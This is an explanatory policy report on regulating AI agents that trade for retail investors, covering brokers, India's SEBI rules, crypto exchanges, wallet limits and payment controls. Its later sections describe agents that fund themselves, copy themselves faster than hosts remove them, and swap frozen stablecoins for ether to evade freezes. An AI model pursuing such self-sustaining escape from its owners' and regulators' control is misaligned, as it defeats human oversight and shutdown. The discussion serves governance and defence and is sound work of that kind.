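Suppose a 68-year-old customer tells an agent to make her savings grow faster, and it puts $20,000 into one small drug company. If a broker's employee had recommended that purchase, the broker would need a reasonable basis for thinking it was in her interest. If she used an outside agent, Robinhood can argue strongly that it recommended nothing. That argument is weaker if the agent is in Robinhood's own app, can see her other holdings and suggests the share. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) notes that the rules are technology-neutral. They therefore cover a recommendation that a broker makes with AI, but they do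 not settle whether an agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation.

Robinhood benefits when agents trade more, because it charges no commission on shares and earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms. The Information notes that those firms might earn less from agents that react quickly to news, but more from agents whose strategies are easy to predict.

Under FINRA's rules, a broker must look into a customer's finances, knowledge and experience before approving the account for options trading, and a specially qualified supervisor must sign off. These checks assess only the customer, so an experienced customer could pass them and then let an AI agent that has not been through any equivalent check choose the trades.

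FINRA also requires written permission before a broker trades options for a customer at its own discretion. That rule was meant for brokers' staff, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that the broker hosts. Nobody has a clear duty to approve the agent itself. Robinhood's disclosures warn that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the separate account would not cap losses on them as it does for shares. A cautious broker could let agents buy options with money already in the account and require the customer to approve every sale.

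### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter raising many of these questions. Seven members signed it, although Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight. Its 13 questions cover the order limits mentioned earlier, when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether a broker is relieved of any duties when a customer chooses an outside agent. The members also asked whether the SEC had formally approved any of these products and whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

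They urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which it withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. It might have covered an agent that encourages extra trading that is profitable for the firm.

The members asked for written answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply, and the members could not compel one because they were in the House minority. Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have adopted rules since then for AI agents that trade for retail customers.

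### India's rules for retail algorithms

India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors on 4 February 2025. After several delays, it took full effect for all brokers in April 2026. Brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and for any later change to it. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, which can use it to stop all orders from one algorithm.

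The broker handles customers' complaints and must monitor what comes through its connection. A company that supplies an algorithm legally acts as the broker's agent. Customers must connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved.

SEBI also distinguishes white-box algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, from black-box algorithms, whose logic they cannot. A company that supplies a black-box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the company must register the algorithm again with a new report.

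The circular's definitions are broad enough to cover a trading agent, although they were not written for language models. The table shows how they apply to three cases, using the exchanges' threshold of 10 orders per second.

| Agent | What the rules would require |
| --- | --- |
| A customer's own agent, up to 10 orders per second | No registration of the agent, but its orders carry a general identifier |
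| A customer's own agent, above 10 orders per second | Registration with the exchange through the broker; only the customer's immediate family may share it |
| An agent that a company sells to customers | Exchange approval, an identifier and, because users cannot reproduce its logic, registration of the company as a research analyst |

An agent that takes four minutes per decision will almost never exceed 10 orders per second. A customer in Mumbai could therefore give a home-made agent broad freedom without registering it, if the broker accepted the connection. A chatbot hosted by an AI company might still have trouble because its requests would not normally come from the customer's fixed IP address.

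A company selling agents would find these rules harder to follow. Like an EU firm describing its strategies to a regulator, it could not say in its research report what the agent would buy next month. The rule on changes would be even harder to apply, because SEBI would have to specify which changes require a new registration. If every edit to the prompt counted as new logic, a company that edits its agent weekly would need 52 registrations a year. But if only edits to the code counted, an AI company could replace the underlying model and completely change how the agent trades without triggering a new registration.

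India's approach makes clear who is responsible to the customer and lets exchanges stop a faulty product. But its identifiers, like the EU's rules on tracing orders, would not show which products shared a language model. The threshold for customers' own agents is a poor measure of the danger to those customers, because one badly chosen options trade can lose them more money than hundreds of small share purchases.

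### The case for access and the case for limits

Robinhood argues that agents give ordinary customers tools that only hedge funds and banks used to have. Agents can save money for customers with small accounts. A human adviser who charges 1% a year would earn only $100 from a $10,000 portfolio, so many advisers would not take the client. An agent can check the same portfolio for a few cents of computing and explain it in plain language.

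Automation may also help people avoid emotional decisions. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied an automated tool at an Indian broker that built a portfolio for each customer to accept or reject. Customers who had owned fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios fluctuated less. Users overall became less prone to sell winning shares too soon and hold on to losing ones. But customers who had owned more than ten stocks traded more afterwards, and their average performance did not improve.

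This is good evidence for tools that spread a customer's money across many shares, but much weaker evidence for agents with broad freedom, because the Indian tool used a fixed method and left the final decision to the customer.

The first reason to limit these agents is that frequent trading is expensive. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined more than 66,000 US households between 1991 and 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%, largely because of trading costs. Many US brokers have since dropped commissions on shares, so the gap may be smaller today, but customers still pay the difference between buying and selling prices. An agent that rebalances once a quarter would avoid most of these costs, while one that looks for opportunities all night could increase them. The agents in the trading contests described earlier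 often traded too much and lost money.

Better tools do not guarantee individuals an advantage over professionals. SEBI found that 93% of individual traders in Indian share futures and options lost money over the three years to March 2024. In the last of those years, foreign funds and firms trading their own money made more than 95% of their profits in that market through algorithms. A customer's general-purpose agent would trade against specialists with faster connections, better data and years of testing, although a supporter of access could argue that individuals need algorithms too.

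Customers' agents may also react alike, since many could run on the same model. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that accept outside agents allow Claude. At about $250 million, Robinhood's agentic accounts are too small to affect large US stocks much, but they could affect a small crypto token.

The evidence supports letting adults try an agent with a small, separate account that buys shares outright without borrowing, because they can then lose no more than they deposit. The case is weaker for options and other leveraged products unless the broker enforces limits that the agent cannot change. In May, Robinhood listed futures among the products it planned to open to agents. Tenev told investors in October that adoption seemed to speed up as the company added more kinds of asset, so Robinhood has a commercial reason to keep expanding what agents can trade.

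## Oversight of agents in cryptocurrency markets

Robinhood can disconnect an agent from a customer's account, whatever the agent trades there. When crypto is held elsewhere, the ability to stop an agent depends on who holds the coins and who pays for the agent's computing. A licensed exchange that holds a customer's coins can lock the account. If the coins are in a self-held wallet, usually only the owner can intervene. If an agent earns enough to pay its own running costs, it may keep trading after its owner has lost interest or disappeared.

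### An account at a licensed exchange

The owner of an exchange account can cancel an agent's access to it at any time. The exchange can also cancel the agent's orders and freeze the balance, and a court can require it to do so.

In the EU, the main law is the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Since the last transitional permissions ended on 1 July 2026, a company has needed authorisation to run a crypto exchange for EU customers. Its systems must be able to reject orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed preset price and volume limits. But MiCA has no equivalent of RTS 6 for the traders themselves, so it does not require a firm to test its agent or have a kill switch. (Perpetual futures generally count as derivatives under MiFID II, and investment firms that trade them with algorithms do have to follow RTS 6.)

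MiCA doesn't mention AI either, but a company that runs agents for customers may count as managing their portfolios. It would then need authorisation and would have to check that the service suits each customer. Someone who uses an agent to trade their own money doesn't need authorisation.

The US has no comparable federal licence for exchanges that sell crypto outright. These exchanges register with the Treasury's financial-crime office and obtain licences from individual states. The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in commodities such as Bitcoin, but it does not generally supervise the exchanges where people buy them. The Clarity Act would have created a federal framework, but it failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026. It received 49 votes in favour and 50 against, and needed 60 to advance, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns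 about crypto bill* (2026).

The agencies are therefore working with the powers they already have. In March, the SEC published an interpretation of which crypto assets are not securities, and the CFTC joined it, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) explains. In October, the CFTC requested comments on a possible framework for retail crypto trading. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) notes that the framework could cover some fully paid purchases where the customer could have borrowed but did not. An agent that only bought Bitcoin outright might then have to use a federally regulated market because its platform also offered leverage. The request comes before a formal proposal, so it creates no duties yet.

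The CFTC may also write rules for AI. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that algorithms used for trading or advice will need guardrails, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

Anti-money-laundering law requires exchanges in both places to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. These checks identify the account's owner but do not show whether a person or a program is placing the orders. They still help with oversight of agents, because an agent cannot pass an identity check, so a person or company has to open the account.

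### A self-held wallet

The decentralised exchange described earlier is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. It trades with any address that pays. Some of these exchanges block certain addresses on their websites, but an agent can send its transactions straight to the contract. Gong expects agents to start dealing with one another in cryptocurrency markets rather than in conventional finance, where they would first have to open accounts and pass identity checks.

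Even the owner may find it hard to stop an agent that has the wallet's private key. Shutting down the program does not disable copies of the key on other machines, so the safest course is to move the money to a new wallet.

MiCA does not cover services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. However, its ban on manipulation covers any token that trades on an EU platform, even if the manipulation happens elsewhere. An owner whose agent manipulated such a token through a smart contract could therefore be penalised if the regulator could identify the owner of the wallet.

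In the US, people trading their own money need no licence, but the bans on fraud and manipulation still apply to them. The main dispute is about the people who build decentralised exchanges. Citadel Securities (2025), a large trading firm, argued in a letter to the SEC that many of these exchanges have an identifiable group behind them, such as the designers or foundations that write and update the code, so the legal definition of an exchange can apply to them. Blockchain Association's *Letter in Response to Citadel Securities* objects that this ignores the distinction between infrastructure and intermediaries. Both sides have money at stake, since decentralised exchanges compete with firms like Citadel Securities for trades.

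Stopping an agent depends more on whether somebody can still change the code than on who designed it. A foundation that can update a contract could add a price limit or a pause. If the code is permanent, a regulator that had registered its designers could fine them but would still have no way to halt a trade.

Money-laundering checks are mainly required of companies that handle other people's money, so someone trading from their own wallet generally doesn't have to carry them out. The checks resume when the money reaches an exchange. In the EU, an exchange must verify that a customer controls a self-held wallet if they move more than €1,000 between the wallet and their account, but this does not show whether an agent also has the wallet's key.

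Sanctions apply to individuals as well as companies, but they are hard to enforce against code. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the permanent smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from. The court reasoned that nobody could own or control those contracts, so they were not property that the Treasury could block.

### Four areas for SEC rules

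In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins named four areas in which the SEC should clarify how its rules apply to trading on blockchains. US securities law puts firms into categories such as broker, exchange and clearing agency, but Atkins pointed out that a single program can now execute a trade, manage the collateral, follow a trading strategy and settle the transaction within seconds.

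He first wants to settle when a blockchain trading system counts as an exchange, which will affect where agents can trade shares in the form of tokens. The SEC gave part of an answer on 17 September, two days after the Clarity Act failed, when it exempted some venues from the definition of an exchange for five years. The exemption lets them trade tokenised versions of listed shares through pools like those described earlier. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) lists the conditions. A venue may not lend to its users, must limit trading volume in each share, and must stop trading a share when its main exchange does. Only verified or credentialed users may trade, according to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), so an agent would need an owner whom the venue had accepted.

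These conditions apply some stock-market protections to smart contracts. But Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers' access to exchanges and similar registered systems, so if a user's agent trades directly on an exempt venue, probably no broker would check its orders.

Whether software makes its provider a broker or dealer matters most to the companies that build agents. The SEC staff statement of April 2026, described in the previous section, protects wallet software that carries out a user's choices but not software that exercises discretion. The CFTC is planning a similar rule. Mahasenan (2026), in *CFTC Moves to Protect Crypto Software Developers*, reports that the rule would exempt developers from registering as brokers if they control neither users' funds nor trading decisions. The developer of a trading agent may have no control over users' funds, but it is unclear who controls the decisions when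 a customer sets the goal and the model picks the trades.

The definition of a clearing agency is less likely to affect an agent's owner directly. Atkins wants to confirm which general-purpose activities fall outside it. Without that confirmation, people who help run a blockchain might worry that they are providing a clearing service whenever an agent's trade settles on it. The SEC has so far dealt with at least one such case individually, granting a blockchain settlement company called PSSC temporary relief that no other firm can rely on (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Grants Temporary Exemptive Order*, 2026).

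Crypto vaults could bring agents under investment law most directly. A vault is a program that pools users' deposits and invests them. Suppose 500 people each deposit $2,000 and an agent decides where the $1 million goes. Their stakes may be securities, because they expect profits from someone else's work, and whoever runs the agent may be an investment adviser. If the agent's developer has left the project, the SEC would have to decide whether the profits still come from someone else's work and, if so, whose.

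None of the four areas involves a licence for the agent itself. Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. That principle has less force for an individual with a wallet, who isn't a regulated firm. The SEC's approach also faces political resistance. *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that in November, senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they said could weaken investor protections.

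### Limits written into the wallet

Owners can restrict their agents without waiting for new regulations. With an ordinary wallet, anyone who has the private key can make any transaction. An owner can instead keep the money in a smart contract that checks each requested transaction against the owner's rules, and give the agent its own restricted key. These checks run on the blockchain, so the agent cannot get around them even if an attacker controls its model and the computer it runs on.

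Suppose an agent trades from a wallet that holds $20,000 in a stablecoin. The agent may trade only ether, on one exchange contract, and only up to $1,000 in any 24 hours. Larger trades need signatures from two of three keys, held by the owner, the owner's sister and a lawyer. Changing the rules also needs two of the three signatures, followed by a 48-hour wait during which any keyholder can cancel the change.

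| Agent's request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Buy $800 of ether | Passes |
| Buy another $800 an hour later | Fails, because the total would be $1,600 |
| Send $300 to a new address | Fails, because the agent may only trade |
| Buy $5,000 of ether | Waits for two signatures |
| Buy $800 of ether because of a fake headline | Passes |

If someone stole the agent's key and the owner noticed a week later, the thief could have traded about $7,000 of the $20,000. Most of that $7,000 would still be in the wallet unless the thief had made the agent trade at very bad prices. A rule that checks each price against an independent source would reduce this risk.

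The details of an agent's permissions matter as much as the amounts it can spend. Many exchange contracts let the caller choose which address receives the purchased tokens, so a wallet that checked only the contract's name would let the agent buy $800 of ether for a stranger. Before trading, a wallet usually has to give the exchange contract permission to take its tokens, and software often asks for permission to take an unlimited amount. A spending limit that counts only completed trades would miss that permission. Some developers can also replace the code behind a contract without changing its address, so the code may later differ from what the owner approved.

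Limits can also prevent the owner from selling quickly when prices fall. If the wallet holds $20,000 of ether and the limit is $1,000 a day, the agent needs about 20 days to sell it all, unless two people sign for a larger sale. The problem is worse with leverage, because an exchange may liquidate a position within minutes, as many did in October 2025, while the agent waits for permission to add margin. The owner could exempt sales from the limit, but then a false report could lead the agent to sell everything at once.

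Requiring several signatures on a transaction helps only if the signers understand what they are approving. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, although the wallet required several signatures. The attackers had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction, so the signers saw a routine transfer while approving code that handed over control of the wallet. Having several AI agents sign instead would be weak protection if they all ran on the same model and relied on the same display.

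These rules all check quantities, addresses and timing. They cannot detect a false headline, a poor purchase of ether, or a trade that is part of a scheme to manipulate the price. They also apply to only one wallet, so an owner with several wallets has a higher total limit.

### An agent that pays its own way

An agent with no active owner has nobody to set those limits or provide the extra signatures. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how close AI systems are to keeping themselves running without human help, and divides the path to that point into four levels.

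| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and computing that a person pays for | That person |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The company that hosts it |
| 3 | Buy more computing and copy itself there | Each host can stop only its own copies |
| 4 | Change its methods when someone blocks it | No single party |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income covers its costs, including the model, computing, network fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one model that can run for about $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. An agent with $10,000 would have to earn about 88% a year to cover that, and most of the trading agents in the contests and fleets described earlier lost money. An agent with $1 million would need only 0.9%, which it might earn from interest alone, so a rich agent could reach level 2 without any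 skill at trading.

It could also earn money from other work. Qu and colleagues point out that leading agents completed only 2.5% of projects in a test based on real freelance jobs, but that result is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The test also doesn't measure profit, and an agent would still have to find clients.

At level 3, an agent's survival depends on whether it creates copies faster than hosts remove them. Suppose there are 100 copies. If the agent adds 10% a day and hosts shut down 20%, the expected number falls below one after about 44 days. If the rates are reversed, the number doubles about once a week.

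Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Agents still accumulate errors on long tasks, and those that rewrite their own instructions often perform worse as a result. Partial examples, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and crypto wallet, mostly depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty token.

MiCA and US law have no category for such an agent. Both place duties on people and companies, so a regulator would look for whoever built it, launched it or profits from it. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share their earnings with their developers, which would create payments a regulator could trace. If the agent keeps all its earnings and its developer is anonymous, the regulator may have no payments to trace.

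The law could give the agent a limited legal status, so that a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. But people might then use the agent to avoid liability for harm they had set in motion. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while still holding liable anyone who enables or benefits from it. They note, however, that nobody can disable a crypto wallet on the blockchain itself, so a court would need help from someone who controls what the agent owns or buys.

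### Cutting off access to payments

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton considers whether the payment system could be used to control AI agents. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote the piece for its staff blog, which does not represent the Bank's official views. He thinks payments are a good point of control because they are measurable and pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies. Governments already rely on these firms to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules.

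Denton's proposal would give agents more restricted access to payments than people have. Owners would have to register wallets that agents control, and the authorities could limit the amounts or purposes of payments from those wallets. Payment firms would flag unusual activity and pass it to someone for review. In high-risk situations, the authorities could use powers prepared in advance to cut agents off. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling", meaning that agents get useful tools, in this case payments, in a way that people can control and revoke. He says the authorities could scale back the restrictions if fears about agents proved overstated.

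Most of this is feasible now for an agent with an account at a licensed exchange, because the exchange knows the owner and could ask whether software places the orders. Registration is much harder to enforce for self-held wallets, because a program can create a thousand in seconds at no cost and nothing on the blockchain distinguishes an agent's wallet from a person's. An agent could also split its money among many wallets to stay below a cap. Exchanges could refuse transfers from unregistered wallets, but then people who keep their own crypto would have to prove that they were not agents.

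Denton anticipates that agents may use crypto to avoid conventional payments, but argues that most economic activity still depends on the regulated financial system and that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. This argument is strong when an agent's owner wants to spend the profits, because converting crypto into dollars usually means going through a company that checks identities, but it is weaker for an agent that swaps one token for another and never needs dollars.

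Such an agent still needs computing. Some services already sell access to language models for crypto, but the machines' owners can switch them off. Cutting off an agent's money would also make it harder for the agent to buy new copies, and it would lose existing copies faster if hosts removed them. Hosting companies generally don't have the same duty as exchanges to identify customers, so Denton's proposal would work better against self-sustaining agents if it covered computing as well as payments. An agent running on its developer's own machine would also escape that control.

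Stablecoin issuers can act most directly. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze their tokens at any address, which would stop an agent from spending any it held there. In the US, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

The agent could respond by swapping its stablecoins for ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it. The swap usually takes less than a minute, whereas an issuer may need hours or days to verify and act on a request. A freeze would therefore work best against an agent that did not expect one. Holding ether would make it harder for the agent to plan. If it kept a year's running costs in ether and the price halved, it would have enough for six months.

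Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sustaining agents rarer but cannot eliminate them. Making them rarer may be enough to protect a large market, since a few small agents cannot move the price of Bitcoin much, but it would not protect anyone defrauded by one of the remaining agents.

Using an emergency power to cut off thousands of agents at once during a crash could also destabilise a market by adding to forced selling. An agent that has borrowed against its crypto may need to add collateral when prices fall, and if a freeze prevents this, the lender's contract will automatically sell the collateral it already holds. Authorities would do less damage if they first stopped agents from opening new positions, while still letting them add collateral and repay loans.
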